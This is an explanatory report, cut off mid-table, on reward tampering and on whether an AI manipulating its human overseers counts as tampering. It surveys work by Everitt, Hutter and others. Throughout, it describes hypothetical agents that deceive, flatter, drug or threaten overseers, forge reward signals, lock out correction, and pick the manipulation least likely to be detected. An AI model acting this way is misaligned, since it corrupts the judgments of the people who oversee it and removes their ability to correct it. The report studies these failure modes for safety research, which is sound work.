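# Human overseers as part of an AI's reward channel: when manipulation counts as tampering

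## Background: reward, approval and tampering

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more of it. A person often provides the reward. For example, a household robot might receive a reward whenever its owner presses a button on a remote control. The robot can get the owner to press the button by cleaning the room, but it can also hide the mess under the bed or flatter the owner into a generous mood. It can even take the remote and short the circuit, so that it receives the reward without a press.

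Shorting the circuit is clearly interference with the equipment. This report examines the claim that changing a person's judgments, moods or beliefs to win approval is the same kind of act as interfering with the hardware, and that no definition based on intention, whether the AI's or its designers', can separate the two. No single text argues for all of this, but much of the vocabulary comes from Tom Everitt, a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and his co-authors.

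### Observed and intended reward

In the standard model, the learning system (the agent) moves through a series of states. In each state it picks an action, a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a number to the state that results. Training searches for a policy with the highest expected total reward, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In chess, the reward can be zero until the last move and then 1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss. If the task is to tidy a room, something has to observe the room and produce a number, and the agent receives that reward even if the number is wrong.

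The reward channel is the whole process that turns what happens in the environment into a reward, including any people involved. An overseer is a person whose judgment of the agent's behaviour determines its reward, either directly or through a trained model. The observed reward is the reward the agent actually receives. The intended reward is the reward it would receive if every part of the channel measured what the designers wanted measured.

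Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small grid game in which the reward an agent observes can differ from the reward the user intended. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is a × (diamonds in the area) + b × (rocks in the area), and since the user wants diamonds and no rocks, a starts at 1 and b at −1. But a and b sit on tiles in the same grid, and stepping on a tile flips the sign of its number. With one diamond and three rocks in the goal area, the intended reward is 1 − 3 = −2. If the agent has already flipped b to 1, it observes 1 + 3 = 4. The policy with the highest observed reward is to flip b and push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

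### How people supply reward

In the simplest arrangement, a person rewards the AI by pressing a button. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, studied a robot rewarded by a person holding a remote control with a "thumbs up" worth 1 and a "thumbs down" worth 0. No program scores the robot, so it has no faulty formula to exploit, but their conclusions were still mostly negative. In one of their scenarios, the remote works only with the owner's fingerprint and the signal travels over an encrypted channel. All the hardware works as designed, but the robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one each time the reward falls short of the maximum.

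A second arrangement, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's judgments to train a reward model, a program that then scores the agent in their place. In a common version, the agent produces two pieces of behaviour, such as two answers to a question, and a person picks the better one. The designers fit the reward model to agree with as many of these choices as possible, then train the agent on its scores. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed the approach in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* as a research direction for tasks whose users understand only implicitly what they want and so cannot write it down as a formula.

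The feedback can also continue while the agent learns. The reward model turns the judgments collected up to time t, D₁, …, Dₜ, into a current reward function, and the next judgment changes that function again. A person who sees the agent exploiting a mistake can therefore mark the behaviour down, but the agent's actions can now affect that person's later judgments.

People can also judge only what they see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an overseer who forms beliefs about what happened from partial observations and then chooses, with some noise, the behaviour that seems better. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, RLHF is guaranteed to produce policies that deceptively inflate their performance, go out of their way to make an impression, or both. Hiding a mess under the bed is an example of deceptive inflation.

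In a third arrangement, a program counts something people do, such as clicking or liking, and uses it as reward. People need not know that they are supplying it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model built on "love" reactions to messages from Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. It was trained on a million conversations, a tenth of which included such a reaction. Users tended to give the reaction to encouraging messages, messages that ended a conversation on a good note, and factual answers they believed were correct. The model gave high scores to emotionally rich, empathetic language, often in farewells, and was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones. The paper concludes that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

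A design can combine these arrangements. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal by reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton in which the reward comes from measurements of the world, while users' reported satisfaction adjusts how the system selects and combines those measurements. The users are still overseers in this design, even though they never score an action.

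### Gaming and tampering

Everitt divides reward hacking, meaning any case where an agent obtains reward without doing the task, into reward gaming and reward tampering. Reward gaming is exploiting a flaw without changing the process that computes the reward, while reward tampering is altering that process or otherwise influencing it inappropriately.

An agent can tamper with three things. The first is the reward function itself, as with the rock tile, and Everitt and Hutter use this category whether a program, a person or both choose the reward. The second is the reward function's input. For example, an agent might glue a picture in front of its own camera so that the task looks finished. The third is the feedback that trains the reward function, which in practice means the preferences a person expresses.

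They extend the grid game to illustrate feedback tampering. The agent no longer knows whether the user likes rocks or diamonds, and can ask either an expert, who reports the user's wishes correctly, or a fool, who is happy with anything. If the reward model treats all feedback as accurate, the agent usually gets more reward by asking the fool and collecting everything, whatever the user wanted. In another example, which they label "possibly real", a social network that optimises for likes wears down a user's "intellectual integrity" until the user likes what it serves. Elsewhere, an agent invents a drug that makes people approve of anything, and another implants false memories of good deeds it has supposedly done but not yet been rewarded for. They also remark that deceit, in their framework, is more naturally a tampering problem than a failure to accept correction.

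Some of the robot's options are hard to classify. Shorting the button is tampering. Hiding the mess is input tampering if the term covers the information an overseer relies on as well as a program's inputs. The 2018 report describes a real borderline case in which a simulated hand, meant to grasp an object, positioned itself so that it only looked to a human viewer as if it had. This sounds more like gaming, because the hand exploited the viewer's existing vantage point without doing anything to their eyes.

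Flattery is even harder to classify. If the owner has always been swayed by compliments, a robot that discovers this exploits an existing weakness without altering anything. But if the compliments change how the owner judges rooms, they change the process that produces the reward.

Usage varies on this point. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), which reports the AI company's experiments on its own models, classifies flattery as "specification gaming", its term for satisfying the letter of a task but not the spirit. It reserves "reward tampering" for a model that has access to its own code and alters the training process, and compares this to an employee who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to a salary. Under that usage, flattering the boss into a raise would not be tampering, however much it changed the boss. Everitt and Hutter's examples of the drug and the false memories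 count as tampering only under the wider usage.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

Everitt and his co-authors argue largely with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows never form a loop. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the reward or other quantity it maximises, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond represents a causal effect, while an arrow into a square represents information the agent has when it decides.

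*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender system that chooses which posts to show a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the number of clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests, but they do not want it to polarise the user so that the clicks become easier to predict.

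We can test whether the second route matters by imagining an impossible case in which the user sees the post the system chose but holds the opinions that another post, d, would have produced. If U is the number of clicks and O is the user's opinion, the quantity of interest is U with O set to the value it would take under d. If changing only the opinion in this way changes the expected number of clicks, the system can influence its reward through the opinion. Influencing the opinion is then a possible instrumental goal, meaning something the system can cause and that in turn raises its reward.

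The graph alone does not settle whether this is so, because it shows which arrows exist but not how strong they are. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives the relevant theorem for a single decision. After one removes information links that are of no use to the agent, a path from a variable X to the reward means that the agent would have a reason to want X changed under some assignment of probabilities, though not necessarily under all of them. For example, if a user clicks on everything whatever his opinions are, an agent rewarded for clicks has no reason to change those opinions. Everitt and Hutter accordingly write that standard agents "may" have an incentive to tamper, and note exceptions, such as a reward function that already gives every state the maximum.

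A path from decision to reward through X therefore shows only that influencing X may be an instrumental goal. The absence of any such path rules that goal out, but this conclusion is only as reliable as the diagram. If the diagram omits the arrow from the robot's behaviour to its owner's mood, for example, it will wrongly imply that the robot has nothing to gain from flattery.

With the arrow in place, the robot's diagram has three paths from its action. One runs through the state of the room and the owner's view of it to the button, one through the owner's mood to the button, and one through the wiring straight to the reward. Cleaning the room is as much an instrumental goal as shorting the remote. Everitt and Hutter coloured the intended influence green and the inappropriate ones red in the diagrams of their 2018 report, but the colours depend on what the designer wanted and cannot be worked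 out from the arrows. Asking which effects the agent intends doesn't obviously help either, because the formal definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) has the same graphical criteria as instrumental incentives.

### Aiming at reward and being shaped by it

All these diagrams describe an agent that maximises its reward. Training, however, produces a policy that may aim at something other than reward, or at nothing. Everitt and Hutter defend the focus on incentives as a guide to how agents behave in the limit of increasing capability, but grant that in practice behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and even the random seed.

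Suppose that early in training the robot happens to say something nice just before its owner presses the button. Training strengthens whatever in the policy produced the remark. The robot might end up complimenting its owner whenever the owner walks in, with no internal representation of the button. Reward has then shaped the policy without becoming its goal. A different robot might predict what will lead to a press and choose its words accordingly. An observer in the living room could not tell the two robots apart. But if the owner leaves the remote on the table, the second robot has a reason to pick it up, while the first one's training may not have given it any tendency to do so.

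A system can move from one condition to the other. In the grid game, an agent that learns to predict its own rewards may cross the rock tile a few times by accident, learn that high rewards follow, and from then on prefer plans that include the tile. *Reward button alignment* describes this change in more detail for a hypothetical AI that learns much as a brain does. If the AI can see a person press the button, and the press always comes immediately before the reward, a few presses should be enough to make it want the button pressed. It will then do useful work in exchange for presses until it can brainwash the person or seize the button. If the designers hide the button, and pause the AI while they read and score an email it has sent, it should learn to want to send good emails instead. The essay rejects both plans as unsafe, and its predictions are based on theory, not experiments.

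People disagree about how often trained systems end up aiming at reward. The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* sets out the disagreement. The researcher Alex Turner holds that the premises needed for reward to become the target are too narrow to fit future systems, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern replies that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Anthropic's experiment bears on this a little. Its researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then let it edit a copy of its own reward code, which they had never trained it to do. It tampered with the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000. The result is equally compatible with the model having come to aim at reward and with it having learned to cheat and kept cheating.

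The difference may be slight for an overseer. Training keeps behaviour that raises the observed reward. If a robot's behaviour softens the overseer's mood and this raises the reward, the behaviour will tend to survive, even if the robot represents neither moods nor rewards.

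## How influence on an overseer reaches the reward

A robot whose remarks soften its owner's mood has changed one of the things that affect how the state of the room leads to a press of the button. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report identifies where an agent's behaviour can influence this process when a person gives every reward by hand. Their 2019 paper on reward tampering superseded the report and concentrates on reward functions that a program computes or learns. The older model is still useful because its reward channel contains little besides the person.

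### A person in the place of a program

At each time step, the person observes some of the state of the world and gives a reward between 0 and 1. Everitt and Hutter represent the person with two functions. The utility function, u, describes what the person really prefers, and H describes how the person turns what they have seen into a reward. H can reflect u poorly, for instance when the person is frightened.

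The designers want the agent to earn its reward only by changing the world in a way that the person sees and rewards. But the diagram also has three arrows that run from the agent's action directly to the person's observation, to the person and to the reward signal. Through each of these, the agent can raise the reward without improving the world.

Everitt and Hutter describe each kind of interference with a corruption function. It takes the value that a quantity would normally have and returns the value it has once the agent has acted on it. If the agent leaves the quantity alone, the function returns the value unchanged. With a program R scoring the agent, the reward at time t is

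rₜ = C_r(Rₜ(the agent's actions and observations so far)),

and with a person it is

rₜ = C_r(Hₜ(the person's observations so far, u)).

C_r stands for interference with the signal. The program can change from one step to the next, so that Rₜ = C_R(Rₜ₋₁). The person can change in the same way, which gives an equation of the same form with H in place of R, Hₜ = C_H(Hₜ₋₁).

The person's equation also contains u, and no arrow leads from the agent's action to u. The model therefore assumes that the agent can change how people give rewards but cannot change their preferences.

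Human overseers also differ from reward programs in what the agent knows about them. Designers can show an agent the code of a reward program, which scores what the agent itself observes. There is no explicit description of how a person gives rewards, and the agent does not see what the person sees, though it may still learn a good deal about both from experience.

### Three ways round the work

Everitt and Hutter look for problems by asking whether each node in the diagram could be misleading as it stands and whether the agent could change it.

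An agent can interfere with what the overseer observes without altering the overseer or the reward button. In a hardware example, a surveillance system rewarded for low crime short-circuits its cameras so that they show no crime. In the version with a person, an agent hacks its overseer's Facebook feed and adds stories about how great it has made the world. The overseer's verdict would be reasonable if the stories were true.

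Observations can mislead even when nobody has altered them. A vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt can point its sensors at a clean part of the room. Human supervisors were misled in a similar way by the robot hand that only seemed to hold its object, the one example of this arrangement that Everitt and Hutter label as real. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), the robot had placed its claw between the camera and the ball. The camera worked normally and the supervisors judged the picture sensibly. A program scoring the same picture might well have made the same mistake.

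The second unintended arrow leads to the person. The equivalent for a program is an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update, replacing the reward function with one that always returns the maximum. The drug that makes an overseer approve of anything has much the same effect on H. Everitt and Hutter point out that corrupting a reward signal affects only the current time step, while a changed reward function may keep producing high reward. Similarly, a robot that forges a press of the button has to forge the next one too, but an overseer on the drug keeps pressing it.

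The place of the false memories is less clear. Everitt and Hutter treat them as influence on the person, but say in a footnote that memory could have had its own node. Since H works on everything the person has seen so far, a false memory could also count as a corrupted past observation. The boundary between observation and person depends on how finely one draws the diagram. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and Hutter count a doctored news feed as feedback tampering too.

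The robot that takes its owner's vinyl records hostage is harder to classify. It breaks records if anyone comes too close or if its charging outlet loses power, so the owner can't unplug it without losing records. But it has not altered the owner's judgment, since the owner still sees the situation accurately and has the same preferences as before. Everitt and Hutter therefore treat the case as an example of people's inability to provide the correct reward. In their terms, humans are misspecified as reward functions for their own utility, because a threat can make them give a high reward in a bad situation.

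The hardware counterpart is a real agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned to score more by circling and hitting the same targets, crashing into other boats as it went, than it could by racing. This is reward gaming, and if the comparison holds, so is the most brutal treatment of an overseer in this report. That treatment counts as tampering only if inappropriate influence is enough, even when the agent has altered nothing.

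The last arrow goes directly to the reward signal. In the version without a person, an automated system administrator notices a variable in the computer's memory that matches its own reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range and encrypts the system with a secret key so that nothing can lower it again. In the version with a person, the reward button is on the robot's head, and the robot bangs its head against a wall. Neither case involves anyone's judgment. The encryption and the hostage-taker's rule about people coming too close both protect the source of reward from anyone who might want to correct it.

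### Why the source of the reward makes no difference

The standard agent in the 2018 report maximises the sum

γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. No reward can exceed 1, so a history in which every reward is 1 has the highest possible total. Statement 9 in the report draws the consequence: any such history is optimal for the agent, whatever corruption produced it. The agent may have deceived the person, drugged them, forged the signal or done all three. The proof takes one line, because the sum contains nothing except rewards.

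Theorem 21, the formal version, holds "regardless of whether H₁ punishes corruptions or not", where H₁ is the person as they were at the start. That person may have hated manipulation and punished every attempt they noticed, but if the rewards were all 1 anyway, the punishment never affected them. Everitt and Hutter point out that a sufficiently able agent will get around the commonly suggested penalty for corruption in a programmed reward function by replacing the function with a more lenient one.

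Statement 9 implies that an agent of this kind will not value a reward less because it came from a drugged overseer. It does not imply that the agent prefers corruption for its own sake, since a history of perfect rewards for honest work is also optimal. Nor does it establish whether the agent can reach a perfect history by any route. An agent that is unsure what will happen has to compare expected rewards, and then difficulty and risk matter a great deal.

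*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a related conclusion about an agent that must infer its goal from what it observes. If we send the agent a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, it may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied us. No observation can refute that conclusion, and it gives the agent a reason to take over sending the reward.

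Their argument concerns the delivery of the reward, but the same ambiguity arises earlier in the channel. When a robot cleans a room and its owner rewards it, the room is clean, the owner believes it is clean, and the owner presses the reward button. A robot that has only ever seen these three things happen together cannot tell from its data which one the reward was for. If it concludes that the reward was for the owner's belief, it has a reason to influence that belief, just as a robot that concludes the reward was for the button press has a reason to press the button itself.

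### The continuity argument

None of these works sets out, step by step, why changing a person should be the same kind of act as changing a machine. The argument can be reconstructed like this:

1. An agent that maximises its observed reward has a reason to bring about any event that it can cause and that raises this reward.
2. When a person supplies the reward, some of these events are changes in what the person sees, how they judge, or what they will give in to.
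3. Something belongs to the reward channel because of the job it does, which is to help turn what happened into a reward. What it is made of is irrelevant.
4. If an agent interferes with hardware in the channel so that the same work earns more than the designers wanted it to earn, the agent has tampered with its reward.
5. Therefore, if an agent interferes with a person in the channel so that the same work earns more than the designers wanted it to earn, the agent has tampered with its reward in the same sense.

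Everitt's work on incentives starts from the first premise, and the arrows in the 2018 diagram supply the second. The fourth is ordinary usage. The argument depends mainly on the third premise, that a part of the channel is identified by its function and not its material, because someone could accept the other three and still insist that people are a special case.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) represents every kind of corruption with one function, which takes the state of the world and the true reward and returns the reward the agent observes. The paper mentions deceived or inappropriately influenced supervisors alongside software bugs and hijacked channels. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the function returns the maximum reward of 1 for the shower,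 whatever the true reward is. If a supervisor approved of anything after a compliment, the function would likewise return 1 for every state in which the supervisor had just received one.

Other researchers use similar classifications. *REALab* (2020), which describes a platform for studying tampering, lists both human supervisors and programmed reward functions as processes that an agent can corrupt. Leike and colleagues list people's feedback as a target of tampering, along with the reward model's code and the memory location that holds the reward.

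This agreement is only modest evidence. A modeller who draws the person as one more node in the channel has already assumed the third premise, so a theorem about the resulting diagram can't support it. The 2017 paper's single corruption function also covers the boat race, where the agent altered nothing. Because that function doesn't separate gaming from tampering, it can't show that manipulating people belongs with tampering.

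One way to test whether influencing a human overseer counts as tampering is to replace the person with a machine. For example, a robot might make metal parts and earn a reward for each one that an inspector passes. It learns that putting a bright lamp behind a part hides the cracks from the inspector. The factory then replaces the inspector with a camera and a program trained on the inspector's old verdicts, and the lamp hides the cracks from the camera too. If using the lamp on the camera interferes with the measurement, then using it on the inspector did as well.

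Now suppose that the robot never used a lamp, but gradually talked the inspector into accepting hairline cracks. The program learns from the inspector's verdicts, so it learns the lower standard. The robot has changed the code that will score it without touching a computer. The same thing can happen to the reward model in RLHF. It would be odd to call it reward tampering when the robot edits the program directly, but not when it causes the same change by influencing the person whose verdicts train the program.

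The test works well for the inspector because a part is either cracked or not, and the inspector can get this wrong. It works less well for a robot cook whose job is to make meals that its owner enjoys. No camera could replace the owner, because the owner's enjoyment is the designers' actual goal, not just a measurement of it. Some researchers conclude that users are part of the environment the agent is supposed to affect. The 2018 model avoids the difficulty by putting the owner's preferences in u, which the agent cannot change, so that the agent can change only how the owner gives rewards. The third premise is therefore most secure where the overseer could be wrong about what they are judging.

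Not every change an AI causes in an overseer's mind is tampering. A robot that moves the sofa to show its owner the clean floor behind it changes the owner's judgment and raises its own reward, but it also brings the reward closer to what the designers wanted. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and Hutter separate tampering from user correction and from accidents by asking what initiated the change. This is easy to determine when a user edits a program, but harder when a user changes their mind after hearing a robot's argument, because both the user and the robot contributed to the change.

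Whether influencing an overseer counts as tampering affects which remedy is appropriate. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes exploiting a reward function that measures the wrong thing from wireheading, which it defines as manipulating the measurement process itself. Designers can address the first problem by specifying the task better, but wireheading calls for systems in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it. If the continuity argument is right, a robot that wears down its inspector's standards calls for the remedy for wireheading. A clearer checklist would help only while the inspector followed it.

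### What happens when the hardware is secure

An invented example shows how the different routes compete. A robot repairs household appliances, and an overseer approves or rejects each repair. Approval is worth 1 and rejection 0. Honest repairs succeed 70% of the time. The overseer approves 95% of the repairs that seem to have worked and 10% of those that seem to have failed, so honest work has an expected reward of

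0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695.

The robot has three alternatives. It can fake the result so that every appliance seems to work, which gives an expected reward of 0.95. It can work honestly but flatter the overseer, who then approves 98% of apparent successes and 60% of apparent failures. This gives 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.866. Or it can forge the approval signal and receive a reward of 1 every time.

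If nobody is checking, forging is the robot's best option. But suppose the robot loses its reward whenever someone catches it, and the chance of being caught is 40% for forging, 20% for faking and 2% for flattery.

| Option | Reward if the repair works | Reward if it fails | Expected reward | Chance of detection | Expected reward with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.695 | none | 0.695 |
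| Faked result | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 20% | 0.76 |
| Flattery | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.866 | 2% | 0.85 |
| Forged signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.60 |

Forging has gone from the best option to the worst, and flattery is now the best. The designers caused this change by making the alternatives to flattery riskier, without making flattery itself more rewarding.

The result depends on the detection rates. Forging has a lower expected reward than honest work once the chance of detection exceeds about 31%. The threshold is 27% for faking and 20% for flattery. Flattery can therefore be deterred with the lowest detection rate, but few overseers will probably detect it. A forged approval leaves a record of a decision that the overseer doesn't remember making, and the overseer can discover a faked repair when the kettle stays cold. To detect flattery, the overseer has to notice that they have become more lenient,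 using the same judgment that the flattery has affected.

The table also shows how much the reward under each option depends on whether the repair succeeds. Honest repairs that succeed earn 0.85 more on average than ones that fail. With flattery the gap shrinks to 0.38, and with faking or forging it disappears. Of the 0.171 that flattery adds to the expected reward before detection, 0.15 comes from approval of failed repairs. Everitt and Hutter chose examples in which the agent loses almost all incentive to do what the designers want. Flattery here is a milder case, since the robot still gains something by repairing things properly.

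Making the robot better at repairs does not necessarily remove its incentive to manipulate the overseer. Once it succeeds at more than about 78% of repairs, honest work brings more reward than faking, but flattery still increases the reward even for a robot that never fails. Allowing for detection, such a robot would receive 0.96 with flattery and 0.95 without, because the overseer sometimes rejects good repairs and flattery makes this rarer.

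Repetition makes more of a difference. If the first detection ends all further reward, then over ten repairs honest work earns 6.95 on average, faking 3.39 and forging 1.49. Flattery still earns 7.76, and honest work overtakes it only at the twenty-second repair. But this assumes that the robot has to flatter the overseer at every repair, with the same risk each time. Forgery does carry a risk of detection every time, but if one round of flattery makes the overseer permanently more lenient, the robot runs the 2% risk only once. The overseer then keeps rewarding the robot without further effort on its part, and honest work never catches up.

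*Reward button alignment* quotes at length a proposal from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that relies on similar arithmetic. Bostrom imagined an AI that values "cryptographic reward tokens", secret numbers it cannot forge. Its operators hand them over one at a time and can quickly destroy the rest if the AI tries to seize them. The first token provides 99% of the AI's maximum possible utility, the next provides 99% of what remains, and so on, so the AI has little to gain from long-term plots. Bostrom reckoned that the AI would always cooperate if it believed it had at least a 2% chance of losing the next token by defecting and less than a 1% chance of losing it by cooperating.

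This protects the signal about as well as possible, but a person still decides when to hand over a token. An AI that could win that person over might face less risk of losing the next token than it would by cooperating. Bostrom also worried that the AI might not trust its operators, who could change their minds, demand more or fail to see that it had done its part. Such doubts would give the AI more reason to try to influence them. *Reward button alignment* describes even a version that divides the keys among several holders as only marginally better than a button on a wall.

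In the same essay's example, the operators ask the AI for a good plan for aligning AI in return for pressing the button. The AI might find it easier to get around the operators than to solve that problem. If it did gain power, it might force people to press the button, drug them so that they wanted to, or build a robot to press it. The essay leaves open which it would choose. Any of these methods could serve an AI that wants only the button press.

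### Noticing, resenting and refusing

One could reply that an overseer, unlike a thermometer, can notice that someone is trying to influence them, resent it and refuse to go along. Perhaps this makes influencing a person a different kind of act from holding a match under a thermometer, or perhaps it only makes it harder.

Spending more on detection may not be enough to protect a human overseer, because an agent can choose the kinds of influence that people are bad at noticing. Engineers can build hardware that registers interference, for example with a seal that breaks or a checksum that no longer matches. In the repair example, the 2% in the table is the overseer's ability to notice flattery, and if it rose to 20%, flattery would no longer benefit the agent. But someone with a false memory has nothing to notice, and someone on the drug may know exactly what has happened and not mind.

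An overseer's resentment can be a strong deterrent to manipulation. If the overseer in the repair example responds to flattery by rejecting the next twelve repairs as well, the robot's long-run average reward from flattery falls to 0.68 per repair, slightly less than it would earn by honest work. This is consistent with Theorem 21, which covers histories in which every reward is 1, because an overseer who bears grudges may make such histories very unlikely. The theorem is relevant only once the agent can overcome the grudge. For example, a robot that could persuade the overseer to forgive it after two repairs would go back to flattery.

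People differ in kind from instruments when it comes to refusal, but the difference gives the agent an extra way to raise its reward. In the hostage case, the owner of the records notices and resents everything the agent does, but presses the button anyway because they would lose the collection if they refused. The threat works because the owner understands it and has something to lose, neither of which is true of a thermometer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the same point about wireheading, calling it particularly concerning where a human is in the reward loop, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm them.

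Overseers also differ in kind from sensors, in a way that favours people. A faulty thermometer has no other access to the temperature, whereas an overseer usually has some idea of what the reward is for, and can realise that they have been too generous, review old verdicts and warn the designers. In the terms of the 2018 model, the person can compare H with u. This is a good reason to want people in the channel, but they are still part of it, just as a thermometer that could recalibrate itself would still be a thermometer. The reply therefore doesn't refute the continuity argument, but it does refute the stronger claim that an overseer is no better than a sensor.

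People also differ from instruments in that an agent can wrong them. Everitt and Hutter note that far from everyone agrees that corrupting a person's observations is fine if it makes the person happy. They cite Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies pleasant experiences in place of a real life. Someone who refuses to enter the machine may think that deceiving an overseer is much worse than short-circuiting a camera. The continuity argument is compatible with this view because it classifies acts by their effect on the reward and leaves open how bad they are.

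How much protection a person's resistance provides depends on which methods the agent can use. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes methods ranging from manipulative advertising, through propaganda and drug injections, to coercive brain surgery. It calls them all "overriding" the human reward function and models them with a switch that determines whether the person follows their own policy or one that serves a different reward function. The model does not represent how the agent flipped the switch or how hard the person resisted.

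According to a footnote in the same paper, there is no theoretical limit to how well an agent could manipulate what people do. Real agents face plenty of practical limits, and people ignore advertisements every day. But the abilities to notice, resent and refuse manipulation are themselves part of H, so an agent could remove them through brain surgery instead of having to overcome them, as an advertisement must.

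## The objection that users belong to the environment, not the reward function

The continuity argument treats the person as part of the reward channel. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, deny this for the users of news and social media recommenders. They define "user tampering" as a recommender's manipulation of its users' opinions, preferences and beliefs as part of a policy to increase long-term engagement.

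Evans and Kasirzadeh accept that user tampering looks like reward tampering, because the user's response ultimately decides whether a recommendation earns a reward. But they argue that a recommender's reward function is an explicit rule that converts recorded events, such as clicks and likes, into numbers. A user who becomes more partisan and clicks more often has not changed that rule. In their view, the user is part of the environment, and the recommender has changed how the environment responds to its recommendations. They call this "transition tampering", after the model's transition function.

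### Where the hidden parameter sits

In their model, the state records how the user has responded to recent recommendations, and the reward depends on comparing one state with the next, which reveals any new click. But this record does not contain everything that affects the next click. Suppose Alice and Bob, two students, have just joined a platform and each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The platform has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

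The model therefore needs a hidden variable, θᵀ, for the user's preferences, opinions and interests. What people read affects what interests them later, so an arrow runs from each recommendation to the next value of θᵀ. This creates a path from a recommendation, through the user's later preferences and a later state, to the reward, and nothing on this path alters the reward function.

Evans and Kasirzadeh contrast this with tampering with a reward function, where the agent observes the reward R(Sₜ; θₜ) but the intended reward is R(Sₜ; θ*). In that case, the hidden parameter belongs to the reward function, and its intended value, θ*, stays the same whatever the agent does. The recommender's hidden parameter belongs to the transition function, and the recommendations change it. They add that an agent in the reward-tampering case models θ* explicitly, whereas a recommender has only a record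 of past clicks.

The last difference matters little. For Everitt and Hutter, θₜ is the reward function actually in use, and an agent can alter it without first estimating anything.

The claim about a fixed intended value depends on what plays the role of θ*. Evans and Kasirzadeh write that θᵀ plays a similar role to θ*, which makes the user's current preferences the target. One could instead let θ* be the user's preferences on joining the platform and θₜ their current preferences. The target is then fixed, and the reward depends on θₜ, which the recommender influences. This is close to the 2018 model, in which the agent could change how a person gives rewards, H, but not what they really preferred, u. Which version is right depends on whether the designers want to serve the user's original preferences or their current ones.

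The remaining difference is where the parameter sits, and a modeller can often choose this. If a user clicks on left-wing posts 40% of the time, we can say either that such a post leads to a click with probability 0.4 and a click earns a reward of 1, or that this user gives left-wing posts an average reward of 0.4. Every sequence of recommendations has the same expected reward under both descriptions, so the same policy is best. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses the second description and treats a click as a reward that a person gives from their current cognitive state, meaning whatever affects their evaluations at that moment.

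We can also describe hardware as part of the environment. In the grid game with rocks and diamonds, we could count the two numbers on the tiles as part of the state. The rule "a × diamonds + b × rocks" would then never change, and flipping the sign of b would be an ordinary transition. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that nobody can identify tampering with a reward function from the standard model alone, because what counts as tampering depends on which part of the environment we interpret as the reward function. If placing a variable in the transition function were enough to show that changing it isn't reward tampering, flipping the sign of b wouldn't be reward tampering either.

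Anyone making the objection therefore needs a reason to draw the boundary between the user and the reward function. Evans and Kasirzadeh's reason is that programmers specify the rule that scores clicks, but not the user. This is a good reason to keep the user out of the reward function, but the user could still be part of the reward channel, which also includes whatever supplies the function with information.

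### When a recommender can tamper and when it does

Evans and Kasirzadeh call user tampering "learnable" for a recommender if and only if influencing the user's preferences at some time step is an instrumental goal. A recommender that meets this condition may still never learn to tamper.

A recommender "exploits" user tampering if its policy, π, differs in at least one state from π′, the policy that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The test doesn't depend on whether the recommender has any aims. Anyone applying it does have to allow for chance, since two runs of the same training can produce slightly different policies even in an unchanged environment.

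The test covers more than manipulation. In one of their examples, a recommender shows posts about a singer to people with no interest in the singer, because some of them will become fans and click on many more such posts. This counts as exploiting user tampering, even though becoming a fan may harm nobody.

It can also miss serious influence. Suppose that left-wing posts made left-wing users more extreme. A recommender would have reason to show these users left-wing posts even if the posts had no effect on their views, because the users click on them. Its policy could then be the same whether or not the posts affected users, so it would not count as exploiting user tampering even though it polarised them.

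### The simulation

Evans and Kasirzadeh built a simulation to find out whether a standard learning algorithm would exploit user tampering. In each episode, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one simulated user, and each time it chooses a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A click earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The recommender sees only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user has clicked. The five users start with these probabilities of clicking:

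| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
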